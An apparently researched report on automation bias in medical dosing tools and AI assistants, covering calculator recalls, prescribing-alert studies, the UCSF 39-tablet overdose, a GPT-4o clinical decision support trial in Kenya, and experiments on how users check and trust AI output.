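The fault appeared when users changed a dose themselves and had nothing to do with the app's dose formula, so users who accepted the calculator's recommendation avoided it. Those who overrode the recommendation had a good chance of noticing the error, because the app showed the wrong amount before delivery and a user who had just typed ".2" knew what the number should be. Insulet told users to type a zero before the decimal point and to check the amount on three successive screens, according to the FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Omnipod 5 App* (2024).

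Similar faults later turned up in the iPhone version. It did not recognise a comma as a decimal separator, so 0.1 units could become 1 on a phone with European settings, according to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System* (2025). FDA records show that Insulet reported four months later that the app could duplicate a digit if the user typed it while magnifying the entry field.

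The other case comes from British general practice. QRISK2 is a formula that estimates a patient's risk of cardiovascular disease over the next ten years, and doctors use the score when they discuss treatment. SystmOne, a patient record program made by TPP, had a built-in QRISK2 calculator that took information from the patient's record. The program matched some record codes to the wrong items in the calculator. The UK's medical device regulator, MHRA (2016), confirmed that some scores were too high and others too low as a result.

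The formula was sound. Doctors who cleared the form and typed in the patient's details got the right score, according to an NHS letter published by Pulse, a magazine for general practitioners. But automatic entry, which saved doctors this typing, also gave them less reason to check the data used in the score.

The error affected up to 270,000 patients but moved only a "handful" across a treatment threshold, according to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected*. TPP identified the fault in April 2016 and corrected it by June. Because the scores were in patients' records, TPP could list the people affected and recalculate their risk. NHS England's *Enhanced service specification* (2017) offered practices £6.50 per affected patient, paid for by TPP, to review those patients' care.

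### A rule that people can calculate in their heads

Choosing an easier rule can prevent some dosing errors without any software. In *What is the easier and more reliable dose calculation for iv Phenytoin*, Prasad, Shenton and colleagues (2013) gave 60 doctors and medical students short exercises on phenytoin, a drug for stopping prolonged seizures. The British guideline dose was 18 mg per kilogram of body weight, while many hospitals used 20. Each participant calculated doses for five children under both rules, with and without a calculator. The researchers counted errors of more than 10%.

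| | 18 mg/kg | 20 mg/kg |
|---|---|---|
| Errors without a calculator | 28 of 300 (9.3%) | 1 of 300 (0.33%) |
| Errors with a calculator | 2 of 300 | 3 of 300 |
| Median time without a calculator | 18 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Median time with a calculator | 8 seconds | 6 seconds |

At 20 mg per kg, the dose for a 17 kg child is 340 mg, which can be found by doubling 17 and adding a zero. At 18 mg per kg, the dose is 306 mg, which few people can work out at a glance. A calculator removed most of the errors at 18 mg per kg but brought no benefit at 20 mg per kg.

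The easier rule gives every child 11% more of the drug, slightly more than the 10% error the researchers were trying to prevent. They thought the difference was unlikely to matter, because staff often have to estimate the weight of a child who is having a seizure. The researchers also knew of no reports of extra harm from hospitals that used 20 mg. But the exercise tested arithmetic and had no patients, so it can't show whether the higher dose causes more harm.

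A simple rule also lets people check a tool's result. Prasad and colleagues advise a quick mental check of any calculator's answer in case a decimal point is misplaced. Someone could check an assistant's figure this way if the reply included a simple rule with the dose, but they would still need to check the rule against another source.

### Which findings apply to assistants

| | Dosing calculator | Conversational assistant |
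|---|---|---|
| Formula | The developer fixes it in advance | The model usually chooses or recalls one for each question |
| Inputs | Labelled boxes show what the formula needs, unless software fills them in unseen | The user decides what to mention, and the model may assume the rest |
| Repeatability | The same inputs give the same result, right or wrong | The same question can give different results |
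| Testing before release | Testers can try every rule with normal, extreme and missing values, though many developers have not | Testers can try only a sample of the ways people might ask |
| Range of questions | Narrow: LoAD Calc covers three drugs | Almost anything |

The errors most likely to carry over to assistants are those made before and after the calculation. People who ask an assistant for a dose can also mistype a weight, leave out an illness or confuse milligrams with millilitres, and a correct formula doesn't prevent these mistakes. One possible advantage of an assistant is that it can prompt the user for a missing value or flag an implausible one, whereas most of the insulin apps calculated a dose anyway. But the tests on painkiller doses showed that models differ widely in how often they detect missing information.

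The size of the benefit does not carry over to conversational assistants. The apps in the trials used fixed rules that specialists had chosen, and the users were professionals who received the patient's weight or full description. An assistant has to get more of the steps right, for a user who may not know which facts matter. The trials also measured how much a sound tool helps, and nobody planted wrong doses in the apps, so the results don't show how often paramedics or anaesthetists would have caught one.

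Faults in a calculator are also easier to trace and repair. TPP could correct one set of codes and know that the calculator would apply the correction to every patient. An assistant may fail to reduce a dose for kidney failure in one conversation but reduce it in the next, so a developer who tests the question once can miss the problem. A user who asks twice, however, may notice that the answers differ.

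A tested calculator is the safer choice for any dose it covers, but many people don't have one they can use. PEDIDOSIS, for example, is open only to health professionals and researchers, and no specialised calculator exists for most of the questions that people ask assistants. Without a calculator, people often rely on a label, a search or their own arithmetic. In these trials, trained staff without an app got between about half and four fifths of doses wrong by the researchers' stricter standards, so an assistant could be much less accurate than a calculator and still reduce errors. Testing this would require a trial that gave some people an assistant, some a dosing calculator and some only the label, and then measured the doses they poured.

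## How clinicians respond to correct, false and missing alerts

A dosing calculator supplies a dose, whereas a clinical alert responds to an order that someone has already entered. Prescribing software compares each order with stored rules and the patient's record, and shows a warning if, for example, the dose looks too high, the patient is allergic to the drug or two drugs interact badly. The software can flag a safe order or miss a dangerous one. Researchers in Australia planted both kinds of fault in an alert system to see how people would respond.

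### Prescribing with correct, incorrect and no alerts

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 medical students in the last two years of their degrees to prescribe for nine invented patients. Each scenario gave a short history and a list of three or eight medicines to enter into simulated prescribing software. One medicine on every list was clearly wrong for that patient, and the others were safe. A pharmacist rated one of the nine errors potentially lethal, five serious and three significant.

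Every student had three scenarios with correct alerts, three with incorrect alerts and three with none. In the correct-alert scenarios, an alert appeared only on the real error. In the incorrect-alert scenarios, the real error had no alert, but a safe medicine had a false one. In the scenarios without alerts, students knew that the software was not checking for errors.

Students could respond to an alert by removing the medicine, or by giving a reason and prescribing it anyway. They could also open the Australian Medicines Handbook, a standard drug reference, from the alert. The researchers told them that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, so they should always check the handbook and follow it if it disagreed with the alert.

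| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the real error (omission error) | 159 of 324 (49.1%) | 28 of 338 (8.3%) | 277 of 356 (77.8%) |
| Left out the safe medicine (commission error) | 24 of 324 (7.4%) | 18 of 338 (5.3%) | 229 of 356 (64.3%) |
| Missed errors that were wrong doses | 55 | 9 | 72 |

Correct alerts cut the share of missed errors by 41 percentage points, and incorrect alerts raised it by 29. When a false alert appeared on a safe medicine, nearly two thirds of students left that medicine out, although checking the reference would have shown that it was safe.

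The 29-point rise may not be due to the missing alert alone. Whenever the software failed to flag the real error, it also showed a false alert on another medicine. A student who had just dealt with that alert may have felt that the problem was solved and stopped looking. The study can't separate the two effects because it had no scenario with a missing alert but without a false one.

Students missed 17 wrong doses per 100 scenarios without alerts, 3 with correct alerts and 20 with incorrect ones. The rise from 17 to 20 is small enough to be chance. By contrast, the number of wrong drugs they missed doubled, from 57 without alerts to 116 with incorrect ones. Perhaps students were already missing most of the wrong doses without alerts, leaving little room for incorrect alerts to make things worse. They also entered 94 wrong doses that nobody had planted. Most of the unplanned errors of all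 kinds were slips in copying from the list.

The reasons students typed when they overrode alerts show that some of them did check. Many who overrode a false alert cited the drug reference. Those who overrode a correct one tended to mention the condition they were treating or write something like "patient usual dose". Previous use is some evidence that a dose is safe, but the dose may have been wrong all along, or the patient's kidneys may have worsened since.

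Neither longer lists of medicines nor interruptions to calculate a dose reliably changed how often students made either kind of error. Lyell and colleagues suspect that the longer lists weren't hard enough to make a difference, since students missed nearly half of the errors even on the short lists.

These rates probably don't apply to experienced doctors. Only 6% of the students had any training in electronic prescribing, and no real patient was at risk. The software was also described as highly accurate, but it missed half of the real errors in the scenarios with alerts.

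Imperfect alerts can still do much more good than harm. Suppose that software flags 90% of real errors, and that people miss flagged and unflagged errors at the rates in the table:

0.9 × 8.3% + 0.1 × 77.8% ≈ 15%

They would miss about 15% of errors, compared with 49% without alerts. About half of the errors they still missed would be ones the software had failed to flag. This calculation assumes that people heed nearly all correct alerts, as the students did, but clinicians in working hospitals override most of the alerts they see.

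### Why most alerts are false

Even fairly accurate software produces mostly false alerts if dangerous orders are rare. Suppose that doctors enter 1,000 orders, that 1% of them are dangerous, and that the software flags 90% of the dangerous orders and 10% of the safe ones:

10 dangerous orders × 0.9 = 9 true alerts

990 safe orders × 0.1 = 99 false alerts

9 ÷ (9 + 99) ≈ 8%

Only about 8% of the alerts are true, so a doctor who dismissed every alert unread would be right about 92% of the time. Flagging all ten dangerous orders would raise the share of true alerts only to 9%. Reducing false alerts would raise it much more, because safe orders outnumber dangerous ones 99 to 1. If the software flagged 1% of safe orders instead of 10%, nearly half of its alerts would be true.

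The numbers in this example are invented, but records from one prescribing system are similar. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* counted 39,286 alerts on 374,133 medication orders, or about one for every ten orders. A review of 382 of these alerts found only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. The researchers chose 20 medicines whose alerts doctors often overrode, expecting those alerts to be less relevant, so the relevant share of all alerts was probably higher.

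PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a guide on a US government patient safety website, cites research in which primary care clinicians received more than 100 alerts a day. Alert fatigue occurs when busy staff become so used to warnings that they ignore them or respond badly, including to the few that matter. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes overriding alerts as a habit that false alerts can create over time.

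### How often clinicians override alerts, and whether they should

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled studies of alerts about drug interactions. Clinicians overrode 79.8% of the alerts on average, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. The share of overrides that reviewers judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. The override rate alone is therefore almost no guide to how many patients were at risk, and only five of the 44 studies in the review examined patient outcomes.

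*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reports override rates between 82% and 96.8% for dose alerts. Two of the studies it reviewed reached very different conclusions, though both took place in intensive care units at about the same time.

| | Dose alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Unjustified overrides, as a share of all dose alerts |
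|---|---|---|---|
| First intensive care study | 93.0% | 88.8% | 10% |
| Second intensive care study | 96.8% | 43.9% | 54% |

The override rates differ by only four points, but the share of dose alerts that clinicians overrode without good reason is about five times as high in the second study. Comparing only the override rates in the first column would hide this difference.

Deciding what counts as a good reason is part of the difficulty. Reviewers generally compared a clinician's reason with guidelines and the patient's chart. One of the most common reasons was "will monitor", which can be sound when a blood test can track the drug's level. But choosing it from a menu is also a quick way to close the alert, and it doesn't show that anyone monitored the patient afterwards. O'Sullivan and colleagues note that such reasons give little insight into alert fatigue.

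Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, make a related objection to using the override rate to measure fatigue. Of the 22 systematic reviews they examined, ten reported override rates, but only three reported whether overrides were appropriate. They suggest measuring fatigue as a lasting fall, from an earlier baseline, in the share of alerts to which clinicians respond appropriately. By that standard, a doctor who overrides 92% of alerts because 92% are false isn't fatigued unless they also begin to override the true ones.

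Primary care clinicians in a study summarised by PSNet overrode more alerts when a patient had several, but not when their own overall workload was higher or when they had seen the same alert before. This suggests that cutting the number of alerts per patient may reduce overrides more than giving clinicians fewer patients, but the study was observational, so other differences between patients could explain part of the result.

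### Thirty-nine tablets in San Francisco

In 2013, a hospital at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) gave Pablo Garcia, a 16-year-old boy, about 39 times the correct dose of Septra, a common antibiotic. Robert Wachter, a senior physician at the university, reconstructed the case in his book *The Digital Doctor*. Garcia had a rare genetic disease and had come in for a colonoscopy. He was due to take one tablet of Septra that evening.

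In Wachter's account, the doctor meant to order 160 mg, the amount in one tablet (counting only one of its two ingredients). But the order screen used milligrams per kilogram of body weight. When the doctor typed 160, the program multiplied it by Garcia's weight, about 38.6 kg:

160 mg/kg × 38.6 kg = 6,176 mg

6,176 mg ÷ 160 mg per tablet ≈ 38.6 tablets

The order came out as 38½ tablets only because the unit was wrong. The doctor typed the correct number, and the arithmetic was correct, as it was for the parent with the stronger bottle of paracetamol. This kind of mistake always multiplies the dose by the patient's weight in kilograms, so the overdose would have been 70-fold for a 70 kg adult.

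The software warned of an overdose. The doctor dismissed the alert, largely because colleagues had advised her to "just ignore the alerts", according to PSNet. The order then went to the pharmacy with a doctor's approval, and the pharmacist also dismissed an alert. KevinMD's *The downsides of automating health care* (2015) reports that the hospital's investigation found that the pharmacy was too busy and prone to distraction, and that the ordering program was too complex.

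A robot then packed the tablets. According to Ophthalmology Business (2017), Wachter pointed out that a person counting out 38½ tablets for a single dose might have stopped to ask why.

Brooke Levitt, a nurse working on an unfamiliar floor, was the last person who could have stopped the overdose. She had given this antibiotic only as a liquid or through a vein, so she wasn't sure how many tablets were normal, but the dose seemed like a lot. She considered asking the head nurse, who was busy, and then scanned the barcode on the first tablet. The scan confirmed that the dose was 39 tablets, according to GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016). Levitt wondered whether the boy was in a research study, and gave him the tablets.

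Garcia later became anxious and mildly confused and said he felt "numb all over", which led the staff to discover the error, according to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016). He had a major seizure and stopped breathing, but survived.

Levitt noticed that the number looked wrong and tried to check it, which people in the calculator and car experiments mostly failed to do. But the scan compared the tablets with the order, and the order itself was wrong. The scan could have caught the wrong drug or the wrong patient, but not a wrong dose that a doctor and a pharmacist had already approved. The drug's label, or a colleague who had given Septra tablets before, would have provided an independent check. So would a hard limit, which blocks an extreme dose whether or not anyone reads the warning.

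Wachter told GBH that people defer to technology because they have become "so used to it being righter than we are". But in UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015), he said that hospitals are far safer with computers than without them.

CRICO's *10 fold Dose Error Transferred with Patient Death Results* (2011) describes a similar but less famous case. A patient arrived at a rehabilitation centre with the wrong dose of digoxin, a heart drug, in her records. Her home medication list had said 0.0625, with no unit, and nobody had checked it against the order. A doctor correctly converted the wrong dose from milligrams to micrograms and ordered 625 micrograms a day, ten times the intended amount. The pharmacist saw a warning that this exceeded the maximum daily dose. Hospital policy required a call to the doctor, but the pharmacist overrode the warning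 without calling. A nurse copied the dose into the administration record and documented giving it, and the patient died.

Both cases show how a dismissed alert can lead to reliance by staff who handle the order later. Once the doctor and pharmacist had approved the order, the nurse saw an ordinary prescription, with no sign that the software had flagged it. Cases like these become known because something went badly wrong, so they can't show how often overriding an alert leads to harm.

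### Language-model alerts in Kenyan clinics

Conventional alerts follow fixed rules, which is one reason so many are irrelevant. A language model can read a clinician's notes and take more of the patient's situation into account. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in and around Nairobi that tested whether alerts from such a model improve care.

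The trial took place between April and July 2025 in 16 clinics run by Penda Health. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in medicine, see most of the patients there. The researchers randomly gave 52 officers access to AI Consult, a system that ran on GPT-4o, while another 51 used the same medical record program without it. AI Consult analysed the notes and orders that the officer entered and automatically displayed advice with a green signal for no issues, yellow for minor issues or red for critical concerns. A red alert drew attention to a possible mistake, but the officer could ignore it and continue.

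A panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 cases with red alerts. They rated the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 494 cases, mostly so in another 424, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. They gave a neutral rating in the rest. The next table shows what the officers did with the advice and what the panel thought of their decisions.

| Officer's response to a red alert | Cases | Panel's view of the officer's decision | Cases |
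|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | Justified | 284 |
| Followed it partly | 573 | Not justified | 716 |
| Did not follow it | 232 | | |

Officers dismissed the advice outright in at most 232 of the 716 unjustified decisions. Even if every officer who followed the advice fully was wrong to do so, at least 289 of the unjustified decisions came from officers who followed only part of it. The true number is probably higher, since the advice was mostly sound. An officer might correct the dose of one medicine as advised but keep a second one that the advice said to stop. The usual practice of classifying responses as accepted or overridden would have hidden these partial responses.

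The physicians on the panel judged whether the advice was safe and appropriate, not whether the patient was in danger without it. Their favourable ratings therefore don't mean that 92% of the red alerts were true in the sense of the earlier calculation. If an officer had already ruled out a serious illness but hadn't written this down, advice to rule it out would be appropriate but unnecessary.

Access to AI Consult did not clearly improve patients' health. Treatment failure included returning with the same symptoms, emergency care, a missed diagnosis and an inappropriate prescription. Within 14 days, treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had access and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers didn't. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the uncertainty range was from 45% lower to 8% higher.

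Prescribing did not clearly improve either. The odds of correct antibiotic use were 14% lower with the system and the odds of a wrong antimalarial prescription were 24% lower, but both differences could easily be due to chance. The antimalarial result is compatible with anything from a drop of more than four fifths in those odds to more than a tripling. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, which might reflect fewer prescriptions or cheaper drugs.

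The odds that reviewers found an appropriate treatment plan in the officers' notes were 71% higher with AI Consult. Agweyu and colleagues take this as a sign of better care, and it may well be. But officers could copy the system's suggestions into their notes, so the written plans may have improved more than the care did.

The trial covers only half of the Australian study's question. The panel reviewed cases with red alerts, so its ratings don't show how often a green signal appeared when something was wrong, or whether officers checked less carefully after seeing one. Most of the outcomes also concerned diagnosis and treatment in general, so the trial doesn't show how the officers would have responded to a tenfold overdose with a correct alert or with none.

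### Ignoring alerts while depending on them

Prescribers describe relying on software to catch their mistakes while also dismissing most of its alerts. For *A qualitative study of prescribing errors among multi-professional prescribers*, Alshahrani, Marriott and Cox (2020) interviewed 23 doctors, nurses and pharmacists at a large English hospital. The interviewees expected the prescribing system to prevent errors, and felt that this made them complacent. They also described overriding alerts without consciously judging them. One junior doctor said that after a while "you just keep clicking the warning off".

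The two habits are consistent because an alert and the absence of one are separate pieces of evidence, and one is much more reliable than the other, as the earlier example of 1,000 orders shows.

| | Orders | Dangerous orders among them |
|---|---|---|
| An alert appears | 108 | 9 (8%) |
| No alert appears | 892 | 1 (0.1%) |

Staff who learn from experience will find that an order with an alert is usually safe and that an order without one is almost always safe. If they dismiss every alert and never double-check the other orders, they will be right about 990 of 1,000 orders but let through all ten dangerous ones. This is worse than having no alerts, because staff who know that no system is checking their orders have a reason to check for themselves. The students did so and caught only about half of the errors.

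The example also helps to explain why the students obeyed most false alerts, while hospital staff override most alerts. The students had been told that the alerts were highly accurate, and about half of the planned alerts were correct. They saw only a handful, in a single session. They were also beginners, and leaving out a medicine probably felt safer. A doctor who has closed thousands of irrelevant warnings has learned to expect less from an alert. People may also monitor a system less closely over time if it usually works, but the students' omission errors show that people can rely on the absence of an alert without years of use.

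Effort also matters, because reading an alert takes work and accepting a dose the software has filled in saves work. One doctor in the interviews described a patient who took a 10 mg tablet of baclofen, a muscle relaxant, once a day. When staff switched the patient to a liquid, the software changed the prescription to 5 mg three times a day, raising the daily total by 50%. Other prescribers said they let such defaults stand even when they didn't suit the patient, partly because correcting them led to more conflict with the system. Someone in a hurry can therefore accept the software's dose and dismiss its warning within seconds, in both cases to save effort.

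People who use conversational assistants may develop similar habits, although none of these studies tested this. If an assistant adds "consult a doctor" to every answer about a medicine, the advice appears with right and wrong doses alike, so users have little reason to read it. If it warns only when it detects a problem, the warning is more informative, but users may also be more likely to take a missing warning as a sign that the dose is right. Relying on a missing warning is much riskier with an assistant than with prescribing software, which at least checks every order against the same rules.

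## Why checking declines when a system is usually right

The medical students who missed unflagged prescribing errors used the alert software for only one session. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied longer use. They had 40 people operate a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. Each person steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine sometimes missed a malfunction, which the person was supposed to notice.

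The routine's reliability, the share of malfunctions it detected, stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level. For others it switched between the two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine caught about a third of its failures, while people with the changeable routine caught about four fifths. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very well regardless of the routine's reliability.

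People could see the malfunctions when they watched for them, but they watched less closely when they had other things to do. The error rate alone can't explain how well they monitored, because they did far better with the changeable routine than with either constant one, even though it spent half its time at each level and so had an average reliability midway between the two. Perhaps its less reliable periods reminded them that it could fail. In later flight simulations, people monitored poorly at realistic levels of reliability and got worse as they gained experience with the system.

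Someone who asks an assistant for a figure gets one answer at a time and can stop to check it, unlike someone watching a display for half an hour. But they may also be looking after a sick child or filling in a tax return, and an assistant that is nearly always right has few periods of error for them to remember. The comparison between the two situations is an inference, though a plausible one.

### Looking without noticing

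Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review attributes complacency to how people divide their attention. People with several tasks attend most to those that seem to need it, and a system that has worked well seems to need little attention. Because the system is usually right, skipping a check usually has no bad consequences, and the habit of skipping grows stronger. The review found complacency in experts as well as novices, and practice alone did not remove it.

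Some people follow a system's wrong advice without looking at the evidence against it, while others look at the evidence and follow the advice anyway. In experiments that Parasuraman and Manzey discuss, some participants who accepted a wrong diagnosis from an automated aid had called up all the readings they needed to disprove it. Similarly, a parent could read "250 mg per 5 mL" on the stronger bottle of paracetamol and still pour out 12.5 mL because the dose already seemed settled. A researcher who recorded only whether people read the label would count this as a check.

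An eye-tracking study of mammogram reading fits this account. Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had ten readers look for cancers without help and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. On cancers the tool failed to mark, the typical reader's detection rate fell by almost half, from 71% to 39%, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The readers' gaze changed much less. They fixed their eyes on a spot 6% less often (0.44 times per second instead of 0.47) and held each fixation for 4% less time (0.54 seconds instead of 0.56).

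The readers seem to have looked at these images nearly as much as before but noticed less, though the study included only 14 such cases. On images where the tool wrongly marked something harmless, however, they raised fewer false alarms than they had without it.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) varied how often targets appeared in a labelling task and found that people missed a larger share of them when they were rarer, even though their only job was to look for them. In one version, where 10% of the items were targets, people missed more than half of the targets. Pooling more people's judgements usually reduces such errors, but it didn't help there because the majority was likely to be wrong. If the same holds for checking an assistant's figures, people will catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer, even if they keep checking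 every answer.

### When a check is worth making

Leaving a figure unchecked isn't always a mistake. A check takes time, may fail to find an error, and gains nothing if the answer was right. It is worth making when

chance of an error × chance that the check catches it × loss from the error > cost of the check

Suppose, for illustration, that a check catches 80% of errors, acting on an error costs £500, and the time spent on a check is worth £1.

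| Assistant's error rate | Expected benefit of a check | Worth £1? |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 × 0.8 × £500 = £4 | Yes |
| 0.1% | 0.001 × 0.8 × £500 = £0.40 | No |

If a check costs £1 and catches 80% of errors, and each missed error loses £500, checking breaks even at an error rate of 1 ÷ (0.8 × 500), or 0.25%. Someone who stops checking when the error rate drops from 1% to 0.1% is therefore acting sensibly. But if the loss were £5,000, a check would save £4 on average even at 0.1%, and would be worth doing. The same person can reasonably accept an assistant's figure for how much paint to buy but look up its figure for a dose of medicine.

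In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study of people who use language models, a quarter of participants said they decided whether to check based on the situation, including the possible consequences of a wrong answer. One said they were more likely to check when an error would matter more and when they knew less about the subject. Another said, "I only verify them if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me." That rule saves effort but misses errors that look ordinary. Most of the students with the faulty calculator accepted a division result more than twice the right answer.

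A catch rate of 80% may also be optimistic. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. With a catch rate of 30%, the break-even error rate in the example rises from 0.25% to about 0.67%, so checking is worthwhile in fewer cases.

The error rate is the hardest number to supply because users rarely know it. Suppose someone has received 100 right answers in a row. An assistant with a 1% error rate would produce such a run 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), so the run is little evidence that the rate is lower than 1%. To be 95% confident that the rate was below the break-even point of 0.25%, the person would need about 1,200 answers without an error. They would also have to know that all 1,200 were right, which they can't if they have stopped checking,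 because they would count any error they missed as a right answer.

### How a better assistant can leave as many errors

The errors that do harm are the ones people fail to catch:

uncaught errors = error rate × (1 − share of errors caught)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an assistant gets 5% of its answers wrong and that users catch 80% of the errors. Users therefore miss errors in 5% × 0.2 = 1.0% of answers. A newer version gets only 1% wrong, but users trust it more and catch just 10% of the errors, so they miss errors in 1% × 0.9 = 0.9% of answers. Although the newer version makes a fifth as many errors, people act on almost as many wrong figures as before. If users had kept catching 80% of the errors, they would have missed errors in only 0.2% of answers.

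A smaller improvement could even backfire. If the error rate fell from 5% to 2% and users caught less than half of the errors, more wrong figures would get through than before.

Users of the better assistant have at least saved themselves some work, but whether that is worthwhile depends on the costs. If each check catches 80% of errors, they could catch 10% overall by checking one answer in eight. With the earlier costs, 1,000 answers would then cost them £125 in checks and £4,500 in uncaught errors. Checking all 1,000 would cost £1,000 and leave two errors, for a total of £2,000, so these users check far too little. At an error rate of 0.1%, never checking would be cheaper, costing £500 per 1,000 answers compared with £1,100 for checking everything.

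To measure how often users actually catch errors, researchers would have to follow the same users as their assistant improved and keep planting errors at its new, lower error rate.

### Radiologists and a simulated AI

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when an AI system's first suggestions are all correct and some later ones are wrong. In the study, 27 radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into the categories of BI-RADS, a standard numbered scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had simulated the system. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category.

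| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced readers, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, were wrong more often than right. The average time per mammogram fell over the course of the experiment, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Readers may have checked less, or they may only have become used to the task.

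The drop from about 80% overstates the harm, because correct suggestions probably raised that figure. The radiologists always saw a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how often they would have been right alone. Sánchez (2026) adds in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, that 12 errors in 40 cases is far more than real systems make, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. By the formula for when a check is worth making, these readers had little to lose by accepting the suggestions.

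Every radiologist began with 10 cases in which the system's suggestions were correct, which served to establish its credibility, according to Sánchez. To find out how much this correct start mattered, Dratsch and colleagues would have needed a comparison group that saw some wrong suggestions early on. Early accuracy may not matter much. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), an experiment in which online workers reviewed AI suggestions in a labelling task, found no association between the AI's error rate on the first few screens and how well the workers did. The researchers suspect this is because the workers were already trying hard.

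Radiologists don't always defer more to a machine than to a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, they gave second opinions on scans that either an AI system or another person had read first. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the AI had made that reading. Overall accuracy was lower with the AI as first reader (80.8% versus 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms.

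### Physicians trained to question AI

AI errors can still mislead people who have been trained to evaluate AI output. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to assess their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as the usual medical references. Half were given unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

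About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Three physicians who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), says participants earned points for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against them, their final choice and sensible next steps.

Physicians who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference across all six cases was 14.0 percentage points. If the planted errors didn't affect scores on the other three cases, the drop on the cases with errors was about 28 points.

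Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. Untrained physicians might have done worse. The trial also concerned diagnosis, not quantities. Checking a diagnosis means weighing all the evidence again, whereas someone can often compare a dose with a printed label in a few seconds. Numeric errors may therefore be easier to catch, if people look at the label and take in what it says.

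### How trust falls after confident errors

People can also lose trust quickly. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), participants played a betting game with 60 questions. For each question, they saw an AI's answer and its stated confidence, decided whether the answer was right, and bet up to 10 cents on that decision. They then found out whether they had won. The researchers had invented the questions and simulated the AI, so nobody could know or look up the answers, and the stated confidence was the only useful clue.

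In the control group, answers given with higher confidence were always more likely to be right. Another group saw 10 such questions, then five wrong answers given with at least 70% confidence, then 45 more ordinary questions. This group bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 cents in the control group, and made the correct decision 78% of the time, compared with 89%.

Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confident errors.

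| Confident errors | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Correct decisions up to question 40 | Correct decisions after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

A single error had no clear effect on bets. After five or more errors, people became better at judging the AI's answers again, but their bets hardly recovered, which cost them money. In the main experiment, people who had seen five confident errors later earned about 4.0 cents per question, compared with 5.2 cents in the control group, although the AI was just as good for both groups by then.

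The loss of trust also spread to other subjects. When the confident errors were all in mathematics or all in trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on that kind of question and by 0.53 cents on the other. Someone who notices an assistant's arithmetic error may also trust its factual answers less.

Trust might still recover with more time. The game took less than seven minutes on average, and Dhuliawala and colleagues acknowledge that longer gaps between questions might soften the effect. A bet is also an imperfect measure of trust, since a participant could bet 10 cents that the AI was wrong. Low bets show that people were less sure of their judgement about the AI, which isn't quite the same as distrusting it.

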